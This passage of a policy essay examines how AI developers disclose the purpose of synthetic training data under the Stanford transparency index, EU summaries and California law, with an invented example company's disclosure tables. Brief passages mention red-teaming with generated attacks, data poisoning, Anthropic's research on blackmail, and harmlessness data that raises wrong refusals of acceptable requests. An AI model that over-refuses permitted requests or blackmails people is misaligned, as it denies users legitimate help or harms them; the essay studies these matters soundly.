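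Amazon's stated goal, robustness, is narrower still. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, the company starts with existing adversarial prompts, has models write more, and automatically generates attacks that span several turns, languages and types of media. But attacks can be used for testing as well as training, and Amazon doesn't specify how much of this material the Nova models learned from. The *Generative AI Development Disclosure* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes another kind of red teaming as part of evaluation, in which experts attack Nova Premier.

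DeepSeek got the point for explaining the purpose of the smallest part of its synthetic data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a passage from DeepSeek's paper about the first few thousand reasoning examples, which DeepSeek made to steady the start of RL and make the model's answers readable. The passage doesn't explain the purpose of the about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek later trained the model on. The index asks about the five largest sources, so a strict assessor would have wanted an explanation of the later set as well. DeepSeek had described that set in the same paper, so it would probably have earned the point anyway.

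The assessors were stricter about other topics. Google lost the point for methods of acquiring data because it wrote "for example", which made it unclear whether its list was complete. IBM's use of "including" leaves the same doubt about its list of purposes, but IBM didn't lose a point for it. The assessors also seem to have treated generators unevenly. Amazon got no point for saying that it used "propriety models" (presumably "proprietary"), while Writer got one for an internal model that it didn't name either. The reason may be that Writer made clear it used only one model.

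Companies that earned no point also differ in how much a reader can infer from their disclosures. Meta listed data sources for Llama 4, including public data, licensed data, and posts and conversations from its own products. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta the point for acquisition methods based on that list, which doesn't mention model-generated data. Someone who read only that answer might think Meta had used none. The answers on synthetic data are "Not disclosed", so Meta could have used any amount or none. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* has no information about how xAI acquired any of its training data.

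### What the EU summaries add

By the summer of 2026, several providers had published the training summaries that EU law requires, including some that had disclosed nothing about synthetic data to the index. Mistral is the clearest case. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's 2025 policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." A year later, in the summary for its small model Ministral 3 3B, Mistral AI (2026) reported that it had generated text and images with its own models, "including Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3". Mistral did not state the purpose of this data, and the form does not require it to.

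By contrast, Meta (2026) does not name the generators for its model Muse Spark, although the form asks for their names. It refers only to "a collection of generative AI models", but volunteers what they produced, such as "ideal responses, golden training datasets and high quality captions for images".

These phrases are only a little more informative about purpose than "Not disclosed". Ideal responses are probably examples for SFT, but they could teach anything from algebra to refusals. "Golden" usually means a trusted reference set, which a developer might use to train or test a model. Only captions have a recognisable purpose, which is to teach a model to connect pictures with words. But the European Commission excludes image descriptions from this part of the form, so Meta may not have had to report them.

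xAI, which is fighting California's disclosure law in court, has also published an EU summary. The blogger Maynard reports that the one for Grok 4.5 declares data from all six categories of source in the template, one of which is synthetic data. In 2025 the index team had found nothing about the data behind Grok 3. Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that the questions about sources showed real differences between providers, while the size ranges grouped very different models together. Six models were in the top range for text and five in the one below it.

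One summary can also cover many models. In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI (2026) applies the same disclosures to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI generated new data for a later release, such as records of agents using tools, readers of this version of the summary couldn't tell when that data entered training or which release it changed.

#### The AI Accountability Lab's scores

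The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades them. By August 2026 it had found 39 and thought another 20 were missing. It scores each section for qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness, then combines the results into a transparency score and a usefulness score, each out of 100.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* evaluation gives Meta's summary 53.61 for transparency and 48.64 for usefulness, which the lab converts to grades of C and D+. The section on synthetic and other data scored much lower, at 15.79 and 0. The section on users' data scored 86.36 and 100, so Meta can evidently fill in the form well.

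Meta's synthetic data section scored 0 for clarity, while Mistral's scored 50 in the AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) evaluation. Both got 20 for completeness. Mistral probably scored higher for clarity because it named two generators, as the template asks. But the scores are a misleading guide to how well each company explained its data's purpose. Meta hinted vaguely at what its data was for, and Mistral gave no hint in the answer that names its generators. A provider could name every generator and score well without saying what it was trying to teach.

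The lab's count of missing summaries may be slightly too high. It lists *Amazon Nova 2* as a model without one, but that entry has the same model card and release date as the entry for Nova 2 Lite, for which the lab did find a summary. The lab also calls Muse Spark "MAI Image 2" at one point in its notes, apparently left over from a different evaluation. It invites corrections and updates its scores when a provider revises a summary, so any of these figures may have changed since August.

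The prospect of enforcement seems to have encouraged providers to publish. The EU's AI Office could enforce the duty to publish summaries from 2 August 2026. Amazon last updated its summary on 27 July, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) evaluation. OpenAI dated the first version of its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July, and Mistral last updated its Ministral 3 3B summary on 31 July. GPT-5.2 and Nova 2 Lite had both been available since December 2025, so customers may have had no summary to read for months.

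### Statements about a whole product line

California's AB 2013 allows developers to describe the purpose of their synthetic data but doesn't require it. Some companies now have web pages that cover the law's topics for many products at once.

On a page about its training data, Meta gives three examples of why it generates data: to add context such as labels to existing data, to make up for having too little data or too much of one type, and to help make its AI "reliable, safe and efficient". The first two don't describe behaviours that the data teaches, and the third would fit almost any training data. Meta doesn't identify the gaps that it fills with synthetic data.

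Meta's EU summary for Muse Spark links to this page for more detail. The page's statement is even vaguer than the summary's and covers all of Meta's AI, not just Muse Spark.

A page from Alibaba Cloud shows that a short public statement can do better. It lists mathematics problems generated by the Qwen-Math models among the data for "Advanced Reasoning and Professional Task Execution", so the reader learns what generated the data, what type of content it is and what behaviour it is meant to teach. The main weakness is that the page covers Alibaba's Qwen language models and its Wan image and video models together, so the reader can't tell which of them were trained on the problems.

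### What companies reveal in technical reports

Companies often describe the purpose of their data much better in the research papers and technical reports they publish voluntarily. Alibaba didn't submit a report to the index but still got both points, because the index team found the answers in the Qwen 3 technical report.

According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba used Qwen2.5-Math to generate mathematics data and Qwen2.5-Coder to generate code. It used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to generate several candidate answers to each query. Alibaba removed answers that were wrong or repetitive, that looked like guesses, that mixed languages, or whose reasoning didn't match their summary. It also removed any that were too similar to its validation questions.

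According to the technical report, this set was meant to "instill foundational reasoning patterns in the model" without focusing on immediate performance. Alibaba kept the set small to leave room for improvement during RL. This explanation is more useful than any answer companies wrote for the index, because the purpose explains a choice about the data. A reader could test it by checking whether RL adds less after training on a larger set. However, the index team quotes this passage under human-generated data, not under the purpose of synthetic data, so a reader who checked only the answer on purpose would miss it.

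OpenAI's formal disclosures about o3's synthetic data lagged behind its published research. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's answers about synthetic data for o3 are "Not disclosed". The o3 system card, which the report quotes, mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", but not data generated by models. Yet OpenAI had already published deliberative alignment, the method it used to teach o3 its safety policies, so the purpose of at least one set of o3's synthetic data was public. Google earned its point with an answer about safety data alone, and OpenAI could probably have earned one by citing its own paper.

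Anthropic has since published similar details. In its 2026 research on blackmail, it named the model that wrote the ethical-advice data, gave the size of the set (3 million tokens) and explained what the data was meant to change. In 2025 the company had called the purpose of its synthetic data proprietary, but a year later it explained part of that purpose at length.

Research papers are still a poor substitute for disclosure, because it's often unclear which product they apply to. For human-generated data, the index team gave Anthropic no point for annotator instructions published in earlier papers, because it couldn't tell whether Anthropic still used them. Papers also cover the data researchers found interesting, so a paper can explain 3 million tokens in detail and omit everything else the company generated.

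Developers also sometimes publish reports on their models late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Google was so late with its model card and report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Among the six companies that the index has scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. AI21 rose from second-to-last to first over the same period, partly by giving answers like the one it adapted from the sample.

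### Reasons for staying silent

The most common reason developers give for withholding this information is competition. Anthropic gave this reason, and Mistral's policy describes its datasets and "training logic" as proprietary. The index team records such explanations in its notes but gives no credit for them. It does accept some explanations for other indicators. A company can earn the point for data workers' conditions by saying that it doesn't know them, as Writer did, and the point for energy use by explaining what information it would need to make an estimate. It can also earn the point for what it pays for licensed data if a contract forbids disclosure, as in AI21's case. Anthropic didn't claim such a restriction, so it didn't get that point. A contract with a data supplier wouldn't normally stop a company from explaining why it generated its own data.

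Competition is a good reason to keep some details private. The prompts, filters and proportions in a data mix are expensive to work out, and a rival could copy them. Naming a generator can also be awkward, for example if it belongs to a competitor. A list of target behaviours is much less sensitive. Every developer of assistants wants better reasoning and tool use, so IBM's rivals probably gained little from learning that IBM does too.

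Anthropic also argued that naming the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That is true, and it applies to synthetic data too, since a company can accurately describe careless work. But a description gives outsiders a better chance of noticing the carelessness. For instance, if a developer generated examples of refusals but none to prevent over-refusal, a statement of purpose could reveal the omission.

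Google cites security, arguing that detailed reporting of training data can help attackers poison the data, reconstruct it or extract private information. The assessors noted this explanation and scored the answers zero. The argument is strongest for web pages, because an attacker who knows which sites a company uses can try to edit them. It is weaker for data that a company generates on its own computers, which an outsider can't edit directly. An exact specification of the refusals in a training set might help someone find requests the set doesn't cover, but a sentence about the data's purpose wouldn't. Google's own reporting supports this distinction. The company withheld the names of its public datasets for security reasons, but in the same report it explained how it generates and uses adversarial prompts.

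OpenAI and Meta gave the index no reason for withholding the purpose of their synthetic data. Wan and colleagues conclude from the overall results that policymakers will need to intervene more aggressively to close some information gaps. The EU summaries partly support this conclusion, since Mistral and Meta both disclosed more under a legal duty than they had voluntarily. However, the added information was mainly about topics on the form, which do not include purpose.

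## How to write and check a statement of purpose

Kapania and colleagues found almost no guidance on how to document synthetic data. One practitioner told them that several attempts to improve documentation had gone badly because the team worked so fast. Others assumed their code or prompts were enough documentation. Developers can write a good statement much more easily from records kept during generation than by reconstructing the facts before a launch.

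### A drafting procedure

1. List every generator and the training stage that used its output. Include programs that write tasks from templates, models that judge responses during RL, and public datasets that someone else's model wrote.
2. Give each dataset one main purpose, then any secondary ones. Count its records only under the main purpose, so that the shares add up.
3. Describe the behaviour in terms that someone could test. "Better reasoning" is too vague, while "solves word problems that have a single numerical answer" is specific enough.
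4. Give each purpose's share of the data to one significant figure, and specify what it is a share of.
5. Explain how the team checked the data and how much of it failed.
6. Report the evaluation that bears on the purpose, ideally with the result for a copy trained without the dataset, along with any known side effects.
7. Date the statement, name the model versions it covers, and give the date of the next update.
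8. Admit what the team doesn't know.

For the first step, Kapania and colleagues suggest recording the prompts, the generation settings, any changes to the output, and the reason for choosing each generator. Most of this can stay in a private log.

Step 4 takes its level of precision from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which requires it for the total size of the data and for each subject's share, but not for synthetic data. IBM's answer about subjects, published by Stanford CRFM, is a good example because IBM specifies what it counted. The 40% it reports for finance and business is a share of the documents in its main datasets, counted before IBM split the text into tokens or sampled it to make training mixes. Their share of the data the model trained on could be quite different.

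In *Sufficiently detailed?*, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) proposed similar detail for the EU's template while the European Commission was still preparing it. They wanted a list of datasets that gave each one's percentage of the total, its purpose, and why it suits that purpose. The Commission left all three details out of the final template.

California's *Civil Code section 3111*, which contains AB 2013's list of topics, requires developers to give the period in which they collected their data and the dates when they first used it. If they also date the models that generated the data, readers can work out whether a benchmark is newer than those models.

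Developers may be reluctant to take the last step, but Wan and colleagues give credit for some admissions of this kind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly allows providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 to leave gaps in their summaries if they state and justify the gaps. A sentence such as "We did not test whether this dataset increased refusals" gives a customer a good reason to run that test.

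### Three levels of detail

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, trains a model called Larkfield 2 partly on generated RAG data. It could describe this data at three levels of detail (all the names and numbers are invented):

- A bare label: "Retrieval-augmented generation."
- A label with the generator and stage: "Marten-70B wrote SFT examples for retrieval-augmented generation."
- A full entry: "Marten-70B, an open model, wrote 40,000 SFT examples from English product manuals that we licensed. They teach the model to answer only from the supplied passages, cite a passage for each claim, and say when the answer is absent. A model judge compared every sentence with its cited passage, and we discarded the 20% of examples that failed. On 1,000 questions about other manuals, the passages fully supported 80% of answers, compared with 60% for a copy trained without these examples. The share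 of answerable questions that the model wrongly declined rose from 3% to 6%. We wrote this entry on 1 September 2026 and will update it by 1 March 2027."

The table shows what different readers could do with each:

| Reader | Bare label | Label with generator and stage | Full entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Add the model to a list of candidates | Check whether its own rules allow a model trained on Marten-70B's output | Compare the test with its own documents, and measure wrong refusals |
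| Outside researcher | Very little | Look for faults that Marten-70B may have passed on | Repeat the test, or build a similar dataset and see whether the gain appears |
| Regulator | Compare the label with the company's advertising | Compare the generator's name with the company's other filings | Ask for the records behind a particular number |
| Rights holder | Nothing | Look up what Marten-70B trained on, if its developer has published a summary | Ask whether the licensed manuals include its own |

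The customer gains the most from the full entry. Warso and colleagues argue that companies building on a model can target their tests better if they know what it was trained on. A shop whose manuals are in German would see that Larkfield used only English ones and would know to test in German. Business customers may already be asking for such information. In Stanford CRFM's index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models.

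A statement of purpose helps rights holders the least because it doesn't show where the text came from, which is mostly what they need to know. The most useful words for them in the full entry are "product manuals that we licensed". If a provider's summary doesn't list a particular website, the European Commission recommends that the provider tell rights holders on request whether it trained on protected works scraped from that site. Compliance is voluntary, and a publisher would still have to know which provider to ask.

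### A worked disclosure

Larkfield's first draft covers all five purposes in one sentence: "We used three models to generate SFT and RL data targeting behaviours including reasoning, instruction following and harmlessness, and key uses such as RAG and tool use." The sentence is true, but readers can't tell from it which model wrote the refusals or how many there were.

The rewritten version starts with the amounts, which are also invented:

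| Main purpose | Generator | Stage | Records | Share of records | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Marten-70B | SFT | 400,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Instruction following | Larkfield 1 | RL | 200,000 | 20% | 2% |
| Harmlessness | Larkfield 1 | SFT | 60,000 | 6% | 1% |
| RAG | Marten-70B | SFT | 40,000 | 4% | 7% |
| Tool use | Larkfield Lab, unreleased | SFT | 300,000 | 30% | 40% |
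| Total | | | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

Larkfield would need to note that the token count for the RL data covers only the stored prompts. It would also need to note that 30,000 of the tool-use records teach the model to follow a shop's refund policy as well. Those records count only under tool use because instruction following is a secondary purpose.

Rounded shares often don't add up to 100%. For example, 44%, 44% and 12% round to 40%, 40% and 10%, and a reader might suspect that the developer is hiding the missing 10%. The developer can prevent this by also giving approximate record counts or by noting that the shares are rounded.

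A second table covers the behaviours, checks and results. For each result, the first number is for a copy trained without the dataset and the second is for Larkfield 2:

| Purpose | Behaviour | Check on the data | Result | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Solves word problems with one numerical answer | A program compared final answers with a key | Problems solved: 48%, 62% | Median answer to a simple question: 60 words, 90 words |
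| Instruction following | Meets every limit on length, format and wording | People reviewed 500 of the programs that score responses | Prompts with new kinds of limit fully met: 44%, 58% | None found in general chat |
| Harmlessness | Withholds details that the published policy forbids, and answers similar acceptable requests | A judge applied the policy, and people reviewed 1,000 records | Unsafe answers to forbidden requests: 21%, 4% | Acceptable requests refused: 2%, 5% |
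| RAG | Answers from the passages, cites them, and says when the answer is absent | A judge compared each sentence with its cited passage | Fully supported answers: 60%, 80% | Answerable questions declined: 3%, 6% |
| Tool use | Completes customer-service tasks with the tools supplied | A program checked the final state of the database | Tasks completed with new tools: 38%, 55% | Needless tool calls: 7%, 12% |

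The harmlessness data is 1% of the tokens, but it has one of the largest effects in the table and more than doubles the rate of wrong refusals. Readers can also now see that Marten-70B was used for two unrelated jobs.

This level of detail is expensive. Larkfield had to train five extra copies of its model, each without one of the datasets. A developer who can't afford that could run the comparison on a smaller model and say so. Reporting only the final model's score would still be useful, as long as the developer doesn't credit the dataset with the whole score.

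### Adapting it for the Index, California and the EU

For the Stanford index, Larkfield would list its purposes by generator: "Marten-70B wrote data mainly for reasoning, and also for RAG. Larkfield 1 wrote data mainly for instruction following, and also for harmlessness. Larkfield Lab wrote data for tool use." An answer that gave only each generator's main purpose would also earn the point, but it would leave out RAG and harmlessness.

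In California, the optional description relates the purpose of the synthetic data to the intended purpose of the system, so Larkfield should say what its product is for: "Larkfield 2 handles customer-service requests. We used synthetic data generation to teach it to use a shop's tools, answer from the shop's documents, follow instructions, solve numerical problems and handle unsafe requests." The developer must also give the number of data points in its datasets, but a general range is enough. Larkfield could write "500,000 to 2 million synthetic records", though it has no reason to be less precise here than in its own table.

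Filling in the EU template takes more care because the purpose has to go in the right field. Larkfield would tick "yes" and "text", name Marten-70B and Larkfield 1 as the generators that are on the market, describe Larkfield Lab in the next field, and put the purposes under the optional comments. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", so providers can add to it.

*Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) lists the 242 questions that the AI Accountability Lab uses to score these summaries. One question is whether the field for generators on the market contains only their names and links to their summaries, so a provider that explained its purposes there could lose marks. Summaries do lose marks for misplaced answers. The summary for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, left out that field and put its contents in the next one. *Quality Assessment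 of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gave the summary's section on synthetic and other data 60% for transparency and 0% for usefulness.

A provider is unlikely to earn many marks for explaining the purpose of its synthetic data, either. None of the questions about synthetic data cover its purpose. Questions about the optional comments carry 3 of the 134 points for the synthetic data fields, while questions about the purposes of web crawlers carry 50 points. The questions follow the template in this respect.

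A statement of purpose can fit in one line. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Apertus 1.5 models, has a line for many of the public datasets about what they contribute. One collection of educational PDFs, for example, "enhances long-context and domain knowledge capabilities". But the section on synthetic data has only a tick for "yes", with no generator or purpose. The institute could have written a similar line for each of its synthetic datasets.

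Larkfield could link from the EU form to its full tables, but the form should still contain everything the template requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Recommendations* (2026) allows providers to use links to expand on their answers but not to replace them. It also advises providers to keep old versions available and to state when a field doesn't apply, since a blank could mean either that there is nothing to report or that the provider would rather not say.

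### Faults to look for

A quick test for any statement of purpose is to ask what evidence would show it to be false. "We generated 60,000 refusals with Larkfield 1" could turn out to be wrong, but "we use synthetic data to build better models" hardly could. These are the most common ways to fail the test, with invented examples:

| Fault | Example | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes pooled across generators | "Marten-70B and Larkfield 1 generated reasoning and harmlessness data." | Which model wrote the refusals? |
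| A method given as a purpose | "We used synthetic data for distillation and rejection sampling." | What did you want the model to learn? |
| An "including" list that may hide omissions | "Our purposes include reasoning and tool use." | What were the others, and how large were they? |
| A quality claim in place of a behaviour | "Synthetic data improves the quality of our training mix." | Better at what, and on which test? |
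| A copied model answer | "We use Larkfield 1 to generate instruction-tuning data." | Which instructions, and how did you check the responses? |
| A reassurance in place of an answer | "We follow all applicable laws when generating data." | What was the data for? |

Assessors sometimes accept a claim about quality as a statement of purpose. In the Stanford index, IBM had to give a purpose for each of eight steps in processing its data. For four of them it wrote "Improves the quality of the data for training", and the assessors awarded it the point. That wording may be acceptable for a step that removes duplicates, but it wouldn't tell readers what a set of generated conversations is meant to teach.

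To catch a copied answer, a checker should compare its wording with the sample printed beside the question, then look for a detail that only the developer could have supplied, such as a count or a failure rate. A list introduced by "including" can leave items out, so it should end with a row labelled "other", even if that row's share is only 2%.

Some published documents give reassurances instead of answers. Microsoft published a data summary for its Phi-4 model that resembles the EU template, though Microsoft didn't label it as an EU summary. It answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the document at 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness, the lowest of the five they assessed.

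After reading for faults, a checker can test whether the shares add up, whether the statement names the same generators as the model card and the previous version, and whether the evaluation measures the stated behaviour or just something similar. Some of these checks could be automated if developers published their tables in a standard format. IBM has made a start with Granite 4.0. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* presents Granite's machine-readable disclosures as a first step towards a "bill of materials" for AI, like the parts list for a manufactured product.

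Two people should score a statement separately before they compare notes, as the Stanford team does. Blankvoort and colleagues instead had one person score each summary and a second verify the result, and recorded no disagreements. This may be because their questions were clear, but people who have seen a colleague's score probably tend to accept it.

None of these checks can establish that a statement is true. Blankvoort and colleagues assume that an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a high grade means that the provider filled in the form well. Checking whether a statement is true requires access to the data. IBM gives such access to Schellman, a firm that audits IBM against an international standard for managing AI. An auditor with this access could count the refusals, read a sample, and confirm which model wrote them.

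### Objections to disclosure

#### Trade secrets

Larkfield could reasonably withhold its prompts, filter settings and exact proportions. The European Commission designed its template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models" and doesn't require the exact mix. Protecting these details doesn't justify withholding the five purposes, the training stages, shares rounded to one figure or, in the EU, the names of generators on the market.

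Warso and colleagues argue that trade secrets shouldn't be a "blanket justification" for withholding information about data from people with legitimate reasons to know it. That seems right for disclosing the data's purpose, but their proposal goes too far in places. It would have developers describe how they set their filters' cut-off points, including measures such as similarity scores, and a rival could copy a good cut-off directly.

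#### Help to competitors

One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that revealing the exact method would do no harm, because "there's no way you can generate the same thing". That is one person's opinion, and other teams have built on published pipelines such as Tülu 3's. Warso and colleagues argue that secrecy about training data protects established companies from smaller ones. That may benefit the established companies, but it is a poor reason for a regulator to allow the secrecy.

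Side effects are more awkward to disclose. Larkfield admits that its harmlessness data raised wrong refusals from 2% to 5%. A competitor with a worse rate could keep quiet about its own and quote Larkfield's to customers. This puts only candid developers at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for requiring the same figures from everyone. Until someone requires them, developers have a commercial reason to leave that column blank.

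#### Help to people trying to defeat safeguards

An attacker could use the exact prompts in the harmlessness data, the judge's instructions, or a list of the attacks that still work, so developers should keep these private, at least until they have fixed the weaknesses. The shares and results in Larkfield's tables, however, would be of little use to an attacker.

Known gaps in the data fall between what a developer should publish and what it should withhold. Suppose all the refusals in Larkfield's data are in English. A Brazilian customer needs to know this. An attacker would like to know it too, but can find out by trying a few requests in Portuguese, while the customer may never think to check. Larkfield should probably disclose the gap in general terms and withhold the specific requests that the model fails to refuse. It can give those to regulators and to researchers who agree to keep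 them confidential.

#### Disclosure written to score points

Some evidence supports this objection. Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter because earlier editions had rewarded disclosures that weren't useful, such as the statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". All five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. They suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

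A company's motive matters less if its statement includes something outsiders can test. Even if Larkfield published its second table only to earn points, researchers could rerun the tests and find any false claims. The main problem is that a bare label earns the same point as a full entry, so a company that cares only about its score will publish only the label. The Stanford team could fix this by requiring a stage and a testable behaviour for each generator. Blankvoort and colleagues could give the purpose of synthetic data as much weight as the purpose of a crawler.

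Better scoring alone may not change much. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency currently depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. A large customer may have more influence than an index because it can ask for the full entry before signing a contract.
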